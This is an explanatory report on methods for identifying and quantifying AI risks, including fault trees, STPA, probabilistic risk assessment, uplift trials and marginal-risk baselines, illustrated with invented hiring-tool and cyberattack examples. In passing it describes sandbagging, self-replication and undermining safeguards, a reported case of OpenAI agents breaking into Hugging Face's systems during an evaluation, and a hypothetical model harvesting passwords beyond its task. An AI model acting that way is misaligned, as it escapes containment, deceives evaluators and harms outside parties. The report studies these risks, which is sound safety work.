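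FMEA covers breakdowns thoroughly, but AI systems can cause harm even when every part works as designed. If the employer hired few women in the past, a component that accurately predicts the employer's past decisions will reject women more often. Likewise, the network model is most useful to an attacker when it works well.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) requires less knowledge of the design. A facilitator reads out prompts such as "timing" or "amount", and the group turns them into questions. For the network model, "amount" might lead somebody to ask how many companies would have the same hidden flaw if the model introduced it into their software. A group that thought only about attackers could easily overlook this. The quality of the answers depends on who attends. For example, five engineers may never think to ask how the hiring tool treats an applicant who spent two years in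 hospital.

Fishbone analysis works backwards from a harmful event. The team writes the event at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish's skeleton and adds possible causes as bones. For a regional blackout lasting weeks, the causes might include the attackers' skill, the model's help, access to the power companies' control computers, and a shortage of spare transformers. A team that began with the model's abilities would probably miss the transformer shortage, because it has nothing to do with AI. Yet the shortage could determine whether the blackout lasts for hours or weeks.

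Koessler and Schuett considered fishbone analysis useful for advanced AI because it can start from a consequence when the causes are very uncertain. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they also warned that it handles competitive dynamics badly. If each developer cuts its testing because its rivals have, every developer's behaviour is both a cause and an effect, which a fishbone diagram can't represent because it has a single effect at its head. Fault trees and event trees, which add logic and probabilities to chains of cause and effect, share some of this difficulty. Fishbone analysis also requires the team to think of a consequence, such as a blackout, before it can analyse the causes.

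System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control instead of failures of parts. It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the instructions that go down and the feedback that comes back.
3. For each control action, ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late.
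4. Work out why each of these might happen.

One control action in the hiring case is a recruiter's decision to overturn a wrongful rejection. Under "wrong time", the team would consider a recruiter who overturns the rejection after somebody else has been hired. The employer would count this as a caught mistake in its statistics, but the applicant would still have lost the job. The earlier estimate that recruiters catch a quarter of the tool's mistakes would then be too optimistic.

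STPA can also reveal the occupation-wide exclusion, but only if the team's diagram includes every employer that uses the tool. The diagram will then show that nobody is responsible for noticing when the same person fails everywhere. For the network model, step 4 is the difficult one, because the developers don't understand the model's internals well enough to explain why it might take a harmful action.

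Some researchers have adapted these older methods to general-purpose models. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the method of Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) starts from aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what its setting allows it to do). For example, a model that can write attack code is more dangerous if it can also run the code on machines connected to the internet. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies assess affordances less systematically than capabilities.

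In open-ended red-teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave in ways that no list specifies. Measure 3.2 of the EU's Code calls for open-ended testing, partly to discover unexpected behaviours. Testers might give the network model a simulated company network and ask it to check one server for flaws. If the model then collected passwords from neighbouring machines, they would have found a hazard that no paper exercise had suggested. But a few testers working for a few weeks will try far fewer things than millions of users, and no test of one model can show what happens when a whole industry depends on it. A model might also behave better in a test than in use.

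At the end of 2025, developers' published plans for finding new kinds of risk were limited. The Future of Life Institute compared the safety frameworks of five companies. Meta described workshops in which experts look for new catastrophic outcomes, after which the company designs new assessments. Google DeepMind promised to keep checking for other areas of severe risk. Anthropic and OpenAI used red-teaming and also paid outsiders to report flaws, but Anthropic's policy at the time, which it has since rewritten, specified no pre-release steps for identifying new areas of risk. xAI had no explicit process. The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

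### How developers shorten the list

These methods can produce hundreds of entries, so developers select a few for their strictest procedures. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives four features of the risks that belong in a company's safety framework:

- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model adds to the danger and doesn't merely replace a similarly effective tool, such as a search engine.
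- **Severity and scale.** The harm could seriously affect many people or cost tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility.** A credible path leads to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to undo once it starts.

A regional blackout could have all four features. A series of thefts from dentists and plumbers is far more likely but not severe enough. Hiring tools that reject some groups more often than others are well documented, but the harm is gradual and causes no deaths. Selection therefore depends mainly on the size and speed of the harm, so a possible risk can qualify when a known one doesn't. A risk can qualify even if there is limited evidence of how it would lead to harm, although the Frontier Model Forum warns developers against becoming "overly speculative".

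OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses similar criteria but adds a requirement that the company can measure the danger. OpenAI applies five tests to an area of capability, such as cybersecurity, to decide whether to make it a "Tracked Category":

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
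3. **Severe.** The harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in, for example, 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly prevent it from following.

OpenAI tracks its models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It measures these capabilities for each release its framework covers, and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches a set level.

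The severity test is very demanding. A cyberattack that caused a blackout, killing 300 people and costing $40 billion (invented figures), would be large enough for the Frontier Model Forum's list but well short of OpenAI's minimum. Cybersecurity is on OpenAI's list anyway because other attacks could be worse, and the same tests may also detect the risk of the smaller blackout. But a new kind of capability that could cause harm only on the scale of that blackout would not qualify for OpenAI's list.

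Capabilities that fail one of the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm may become "Research Categories". There are five of these:

- long-range autonomy, in which a model carries out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests from how it performs in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself and acquires resources;
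- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological threats.

For these, OpenAI promises to describe the paths to harm in more detail, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. This partly addresses NIST's point that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is low. However, OpenAI doesn't commit to testing every release for them, so a risk that is hard to measure gets weaker protection whatever its size.

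The 2025 version of the framework was still in use in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), but in September it applied the existing cybersecurity threshold to its new model Astra and gave the model the highest rating, Critical (*Path to Astra*).

There are good reasons to keep such a list short. Testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon takes scarce specialists, and a company that spread them over two hundred risks would examine none of those risks properly. People can also correct many smaller harms after they appear, for example by interviewing an applicant who was wrongly rejected, but they can't reverse a pandemic. The Frontier Model Forum says governments broadly agree about the most extreme risks, whereas views on other AI risks may vary between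 cultures. It also says many developers manage the remaining risks under broader policies, so a risk left out of the framework isn't necessarily ignored.

### Objections to the short list

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that companies make no allowance for risks they have failed to identify. They wrote the essay for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to end in disaster, though the series gives its authors' own views. They compare risk management to crossing a minefield, where a developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on mines it can't yet detect. They found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did best at the first task and largely neglected the third.

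Collman and colleagues' clearest evidence is an inconsistency in Anthropic's March 2025 policy. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had examined every substantial threat. But the policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because Anthropic did not understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that Anthropic could justify leaving persuasion out if it estimated the risk to be low, but not because it lacked understanding.

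Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including risks that nobody has identified, and to stop if it exceeds the benefits. This is harder to defend in practice. A developer can't calculate the probability of something it hasn't thought of, and a figure with no evidence behind it could make the assessment look more complete than it is. Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering requires a number, even a guess, because other people can then criticise it. That may be true, but a critic would have as little evidence as the developer. Developers could much more easily meet a more modest demand that every assessment state what they would do about a missed risk.

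Developers have since answered a related complaint from Collman and colleagues, that companies treated test results as the limit of what a model could do, when users might later get more out of it. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. OpenAI also says it has sometimes assumed a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. These margins allow for errors in measuring listed risks but don't cover risks missing from the list.

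A developer can also be surprised by a risk it has listed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the evaluation organisation METR later reported. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had already mentioned models that bypass the isolated environments meant to contain them. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. A list of risks therefore needs to include where each one could arise.

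Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, criticises how companies choose which risks to list. He compares the safety documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote voluntarily with those they produce to comply with the law. He argues that a company tends to keep a risk in its own framework if the company can measure it, it is severe enough, it can be audited, and addressing it wouldn't put the company at too great a competitive disadvantage. He calls important risks that don't meet these criteria "orphan risks", and the gap between the risks a company selects and those that regulators select for it the "safety differential".

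Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, gave it the same status as cybersecurity. The second version dropped it, and in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with California's law and the EU's Code. Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly become more likely in between, and he attributes its return to regulation.

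OpenAI reasonably argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand for this risk, since an influence campaign depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches. Removing persuasion from the framework therefore didn't mean ignoring it. But Maynard points out that the public lost the published thresholds and commitments it could have used to check OpenAI's work. Legal pressure has restored only part of what was lost. OpenAI says that it estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks in the new document, but that its approach to manipulation remains "exploratory".

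Companies sometimes include such risks by choice. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Google DeepMind's framework listed harmful manipulation in September 2025, so the filters Maynard describes are tendencies rather than fixed rules. His comparison also can't reveal a risk missing from both kinds of document. Both could leave out the thefts from small firms and the hidden flaw in many companies' software, so an assessor has to look for such risks directly.

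### A specimen risk register

Assessors keep the results of their search in a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that it record the risks, the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and the changes between versions. The register should also show how well each control works, which is often uncertain for AI because many controls are new and have little track record in real use.

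The example below is invented. Entries marked H concern the hiring tool at one employer, and those marked N concern the network model before release.

| Risk | Grade | How the assessor found it | Main assumption | Control, and evidence that it works | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1. The tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men | Known | Recruiters reread rejected applications | The vendor has not retrained the tool since the count | Recruiters overturn mistakes; a sample shows they catch a quarter | Version 3: now counts late corrections separately |
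| H2. The tool misreads dates and removes work experience | Reasonably foreseeable | FMEA | Applicants upload CVs in many formats | Comparison with the application form; no test yet | Version 2: new entry |
| H3. The same people fail at most employers in an occupation | Possible | STPA with all employers in the diagram | Most employers buy the same tool | None | Version 3: new entry |
| H4. Unidentified risks of the tool | Unknown | No method finds these in advance | The list is incomplete | Any applicant can ask for a human decision; few know they can | Version 1 |
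| N1. Thieves break into small firms | Reasonably foreseeable | Incident databases and misuse of earlier models | Criminals will switch to the new model | Account bans; these slowed misuse of earlier models | Version 1 |
| N2. A small group blacks out a region for weeks | Possible | Fishbone analysis | The attackers can reach the control computers | The model refuses attack requests; laboratory tests only | Version 2: adds the shortage of transformers |
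| N3. The model puts one hidden flaw into many companies' software | Possible | SWIFT | Companies rarely check the code | Automatic scans for flaws; no test yet | Version 2: new entry |
| N4. The model attacks machines outside its task | Reasonably foreseeable | Open-ended red-teaming | The simulated network resembles real ones | Isolation from the internet; testers are still trying to break it | Version 3: new entry |
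| N5. Unidentified risks of the model | Unknown | No method finds these in advance | The list is incomplete | Release to 500 customers first, with staff free to investigate surprises | Version 3: adds the record of past omissions |

The record of past omissions in N5 gives the developer some evidence of how incomplete its list is. Suppose the developer's earlier models caused 40 recorded kinds of harm, and its registers had listed 34 of them beforehand. The developer missed 6, or 15%, so it could plan for its list to miss a similar share of the new model's harms, and perhaps more if the new model can do things the earlier ones could not.

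The 15% is a low estimate because it leaves out harms nobody has noticed yet. It also does not measure how severe the next surprise will be, since all six omissions might have been minor. The developer can still use the entry to decide who investigates a surprise and who has the authority to halt the release. Collman and colleagues describe a similar practice in the petroleum industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn "Unknown" risks into "Known" ones that managers must reduce or formally accept.

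## Tracing the path to harm and measuring what the AI system adds

Entry N2 in the specimen register gives an outcome (a regional blackout lasting weeks) and a few of its causes. Before estimating its probability, the assessor has to write out each step between the model and the blackout. The assessor also has to work out how much the model contributes, since a group might attack the power companies without it.

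### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

A fault tree starts from the harm, which engineers call the top event, and works backwards. The assessor lists what would have to happen for the top event to occur, then does the same for each item on the list. An AND gate means everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one item is enough.

Bell Laboratories introduced fault tree analysis in 1962 to assess a missile launch control system, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

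A small fault tree for the blackout could look like this. The figures are invented and cover one year, and each assumes that the attack has reached that step.

- Top event: a region loses power for weeks. All four of these must happen (AND):
  - A small group tries to attack several power companies: 20%.
  - The group gets working attack code: 37%. Either of these is enough (OR):
    - The model can write it: 30%.
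    - The group can write or buy it without the model: 10%.
  - The power companies fail to stop the intrusion: 25%.
  - The companies lack the spare transformers to restore power quickly: 20%.

If the two sources of code are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37. Multiplying the four main items gives 0.2 × 0.37 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.0037, or 3.7 in a thousand per year.

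The tree also helps the assessor compare remedies. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, which differ only in where the code comes from. Both include the transformer shortage, so halving the chance of a shortage would halve the risk, to about 1.9 per thousand. If the model refused every attack request, the risk would fall further, to 1 per thousand. No change to the model could lower the risk any further, because the group could still get code elsewhere.

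The accuracy of the total depends on the assumptions about how the steps affect each other. If the model's code were also harder to detect, so that the companies failed to stop it 50% of the time instead of 25%, the total would rise to 6.7 per thousand. An assessor who estimated each step separately could easily miss this increase.

A fault tree can describe a disaster that has never happened. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) contains one whose branches include attempts to build a superintelligence and the presence of technology to keep it safe. The logic of such a tree can be sound even if nobody has good figures to put in it.

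Event trees run in the other direction, from a trigger to its possible outcomes. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases, without adequate safeguards, a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). The assessor asks whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect those attacks, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. Depending on the answers, the outcome is minor disruption or widespread grid failure.

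An event tree is useful when one trigger can cause harms of very different sizes. In the invented case, there is a 7.4% chance that a group attacks with working code. This is made up of a 5.6% chance that the companies stop the intrusion, a 1.5% chance of a blackout lasting hours or days, and a 0.37% chance of one lasting weeks. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts often combine the methods, using a fault tree to work out how likely each safeguard in an event tree is to fail.

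A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at one critical event, such as attackers gaining control of the power companies' computers. The causes go on the left, along with controls that might prevent the event, such as the model's refusals and account bans. The consequences go on the right, along with controls that might limit them, such as spare transformers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) applies the method to a model that gives someone information on making biological weapons.

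*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends bow-tie diagrams because they are quick and simple, and because attention to controls gives a fuller picture of the actual risk. It also warns that they can oversimplify and often record what people already know instead of producing new knowledge. The employer could draw one for the hiring tool, but because the employer can already count wrongful rejections, the diagram would mainly help it decide where to intervene.

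### Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the wider practice of estimating risk from such sequences. Jackson and colleagues consider its classical form poorly suited to AI because it assumes that engineers can specify most failures in advance.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts modern AI models with power grids. An engineer can estimate a grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. A modern AI model doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram.

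The PRA for AI method replaces the list of parts with the aspects mentioned earlier: capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances. A fourth category, impact domains, covers the areas of life where harm occurs, such as infrastructure or people's health.

Assessors go through the aspects in turn and look for hazards in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they hold everything else fixed and imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level. They also consider harm from both competence and incompetence. The blackout requires a model that writes attack code well, while the hidden flaw in many companies' software requires one that writes ordinary code badly. In more detailed assessments, they examine pairs of aspects, such as attack knowledge and internet access.

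The assessors then trace a pathway with six elements. For the network model, these could be:

1. a source aspect, the model's knowledge of code;
2. a hazard close to that source, the model's ability to bypass security controls;
3. an intermediate step, in which an intruder's account slips past automated alerts;
4. a "propagation operator", the way a risk spreads or grows between steps, such as attackers reusing one method against several companies;
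5. a hazard close to the harm, the attackers' control of the grid;
6. a terminal aspect, here infrastructure, where people lose power.

Assessors can build the pathway forwards with event trees or backwards with fault trees. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using both, since working back from a blackout may reveal a step that an assessor starting from the model would overlook.

Next, the assessors place the outcome in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The severity bands begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for other kinds of harm. Each likelihood band is ten times less likely than the one above it, except at the bottom, which is for events that are practically impossible. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of it looks like this:

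| Likelihood over the period assessed | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A blackout that has a 3.7 in 1,000 chance of happening and would kill 1,000 people (an invented toll) scores a 5. A one-in-a-million chance of killing half the people in a country of a billion scores at least a 6. Extreme possible risks therefore stay near the top of the results even if the assessor thinks they are very unlikely.

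The bands are wide because Wisakanto and colleagues want to avoid false precision. Their width also makes the method fairly tolerant of error, since outside the bottom band a tenfold error in likelihood changes the risk level by at most one. But people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart, as Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge. An assessor could be wrong by a factor of a thousand about the likelihood of something that has never happened.

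To estimate the likelihood, assessors break the scenario into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified example:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability is misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given the misuse)

The fault tree's figures give a 30% chance that the model can write the code and a 20% chance that a group then uses it. Harm then requires that the companies both fail to stop the intrusion and lack transformers, which has a 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% chance. Multiplying the three chances gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 3 per thousand. The fault tree gave 3.7 per thousand because it also included attacks in which only the other source of code works.

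The three-factor formula describes misuse, so it doesn't fit the hidden software flaw, which the model introduces by accident. It can also obscure the number of attempts. If ten groups attacked instead of one, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to account for dependence between steps and for how often opportunities arise, but the formula doesn't explicitly include either.

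Assessors must record their evidence and assumptions, and say how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. They must also state the period their assessment covers, such as one year or five, which none of the frameworks compared earlier requires. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and then keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. The headline result for each group of aspects is its highest risk level, not an average.

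Taking the highest estimate protects against a team persuading itself to dismiss a serious risk, but it also pushes results upwards. A system with one scenario at level 5 gets the same headline result as a system with forty, though a separate table counts the scenarios at each level.

Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, call the method "robust and defensible". That is generous, because the published tool was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests. Wisakanto and colleagues also concede that different assessors may not reproduce each other's figures and that estimates for unprecedented events are hard to validate. They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". This is a sensible choice for the network model, which could cause harm in hundreds of ways. It suits the hiring tool less well because the lowest band for lost work begins at 300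 people unemployed for at least a year, which one employer's unequal rejections might never reach.

### What tests can show about the AI system's part

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, mainly help estimate the first factor in the formula. If a test showed beyond doubt that the network model could write the attack code, the 30% would become 100%, and the result would rise from 3 to 10 per thousand. The other two factors would remain as uncertain as before. Yet developers rely heavily on benchmark scores when they set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger safeguards.

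A benchmark, like OpenAI's tests, gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a poor score is weaker evidence than a good one. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that red-teaming has the same limitation, because testers who fail to make a model do something have not shown that it can't.

Red-team success rates can still help estimate one step in the path to harm. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor could use that rate as partial evidence of how likely a criminal is to do the same. But criminals can make more attempts than testers, and they can share whatever works.

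Neither method measures uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the AI system than without it. To measure that, researchers need to compare people who have access to the system with people who don't. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners on-screen biology problems with security implications. Those who could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting the models' full benefit.

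Laboratory work produced a much less dramatic result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and LLMs (77 people). The models ran without the safety classifiers that usually block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

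The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

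The people with LLMs did somewhat better on partial measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without LLMs, though this difference also narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under their statistical model, the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, and the probability of at least some benefit is 86%. Because they added this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

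Several factors probably explain why LLMs helped beginners less with laboratory work than with tasks on a computer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have been able to recognise the mistakes. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. The two studies measured different things, so their ratios are not directly comparable. But an assessor who used 4.16 for a laboratory step where 1.4 was right would overstate what the LLM adds to that step about threefold.

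The upper limit of 2.62 reflects uncertainty about the models in the trial, most of which came out before the summer of 2025, so newer models could exceed it. GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. A newer model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences could remove one of the main obstacles, while the difficulty of learning to handle cells might remain. Nobody can calculate the combined effect from benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case for frontier models.

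The trial also provides little evidence about exceptional people. It measured an average over beginners, most of them undergraduates, so it could understate the danger if a catastrophe depends on one unusually capable or persistent person. It could also overstate the danger, because participants did the tasks separately and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. A real attacker would have to do both and carry out the tasks as one continuous project.

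For the network model, the gap between tests and real attacks may be smaller. Attackers work at a computer, where the model can carry out steps itself, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into a real company. A developer still shouldn't use the 1.4 from biology in its own estimates. It would need a trial in which people attack realistic networks with and without the model, preferably while defenders try to stop them. The results of such trials also become outdated quickly. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025, and companies had released newer models by the time the study was published in February 2026.

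### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a stated baseline. In the fault tree, the total was 3.7 per thousand, and it would be 1 per thousand if the group had to find its code elsewhere. The model's marginal risk is therefore 2.7 per thousand. The three-factor formula gave 3 because it counts a few attacks in which the other source of code would have worked too. This calculation assumes that the same number of groups would try with or without the model. If the model led more groups to attack, its marginal risk would be higher.

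An employer can compare its hiring tool with the recruiters it replaces. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such comparisons when the right answer can't be established in every case. In hiring, for example, an employer seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Suppose recruiters working alone had produced a gap between women and men of 9 wrongful rejections per thousand (an invented figure), compared with 11 for the tool. The tool's marginal risk would be only 2 per thousand, but women would still face the full gap of 11. A small marginal risk therefore doesn't show that the new process is good, because the old one may have been bad too.

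*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours measuring marginal risk, the risk that AI adds, where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. It recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Where AI creates a new danger, there is no earlier risk to compare against. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which starts from the risk without LLMs, notes that loss of control has no such baseline.

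Developers can choose among several baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. A company can also compare its model with competitors' models. OpenAI's "net new" test uses the state of the world at an early date, such as 2021. But *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

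The choice can change the answer completely. Suppose a rival has already released a model that is just as good at writing attack code. The network model's developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero compared with a world that contains the rival's model, and the rival can do the same in reverse. Yet the two models together add 2.7 per thousand, which neither company's report would include.

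GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but reports that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. This has some justification because strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can simply use another. But every competitor can make the same argument, so each can relax its safeguards by pointing to the others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a similar worry about counting models that competitors are only expected to release, since each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

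The forum post *marginal risk is bs* dismisses the idea of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. It draws a comparison with a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month. Few people would accept the defence that other laboratories are just as careless.

In the discussion below the post, one participant argued that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another doubted this, and the marginal risk can indeed be much smaller. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be 99.2%. Removing one developer would lower it only to 96%, so that developer's marginal risk would be 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, despite its own 80% chance of causing a catastrophe.

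A baseline that moves with each release causes a further problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a "slippery slope" on which people accept progressively more dangerous models. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk rises without anyone detecting it. Suppose the risk of a long blackout starts at 1 per thousand per year, each release adds 20% to the risk after the last one, and the developer's rule allows any increase below 25% (all invented figures):

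| Release | Annual risk per thousand | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 2.49 | 20% | 149% |

Every release passes, but the five together multiply the risk by about 2.5. With a fixed baseline, the developer would have had to stop at the second release. In practice, the total might not rise this much. If power companies became twice as good at stopping intrusions over the same period, the risk would end at about 1.24 times its original level. But a developer that compares each model only with the last would miss both the cumulative increase from its models and the power companies' improvement.

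A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes harder to measure over time. To create a group without AI, Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Even so, four of the 76 people in that group reported using AI tools occasionally. As fewer people work without AI tools, researchers will have to rely more on restrictions like these, or on records from before the tools existed.

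## Putting numbers on probability and severity

When a harm has happened many times, an assessor can estimate its size by counting. The hiring tool shows how precise such a count can be. Criminal use of the network model needs a different approach, because no one has a complete list of attackers or failed attacks.

### Counting a known harm

Suppose a national retailer uses the hiring tool for all its vacancies, and 6,000 qualified women apply each year. (These figures are invented and replace the earlier ones for a smaller employer.) After recruiters correct some of the tool's mistakes, the retailer still wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men. It therefore wrongly rejects 720 women a year. At the men's rate it would wrongly reject 480, so the unequal part of the harm is 240 rejections a year.

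The retailer would learn these percentages from an audit. Experienced recruiters reread applications without seeing the tool's decisions until they have found 1,500 qualified women and 1,500 qualified men. They then find that the retailer had rejected 180 of the women and 120 of the men. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample to another, is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,500 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,500) ≈ 0.011

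Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 2.1 percentage points either side of the 4-point gap. For 6,000 women, that is roughly 110 to 370 extra rejections a year. An audit a quarter of the size would double the margin, so the range would run from slightly below zero to about 500, and the retailer could not rule out that it treats men and women equally.

The range accounts only for random sampling error. If the recruiters doing the audit undervalue people with career breaks, as the tool does, they will class some qualified women as unqualified and leave them out of the count, and a larger sample would not correct this.

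The severity of the harm also has to be estimated separately from the number of rejections. If the retailer hires one in ten of the qualified applicants who get through, about 24 of the 240 rejected women would otherwise have been hired. If they lose an average of four months' pay at $3,000 a month, the total loss is $288,000. This total leaves out the other 216 women, whom the retailer treated unfairly even though they would not have been hired.

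### Breaking misuse into factors

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, describes a method for harms that nobody can audit in this way. For deliberate misuse, the method multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

Suppose criminals break into mid-sized firms, lock their data and demand a ransom. The figures below are invented. Each probability assumes the attackers have completed the previous step.

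| Factor | Without AI | With the network model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| They get into the firm's network | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| They run their own program there | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They spread to the important machines | 0.4 | 0.6 |
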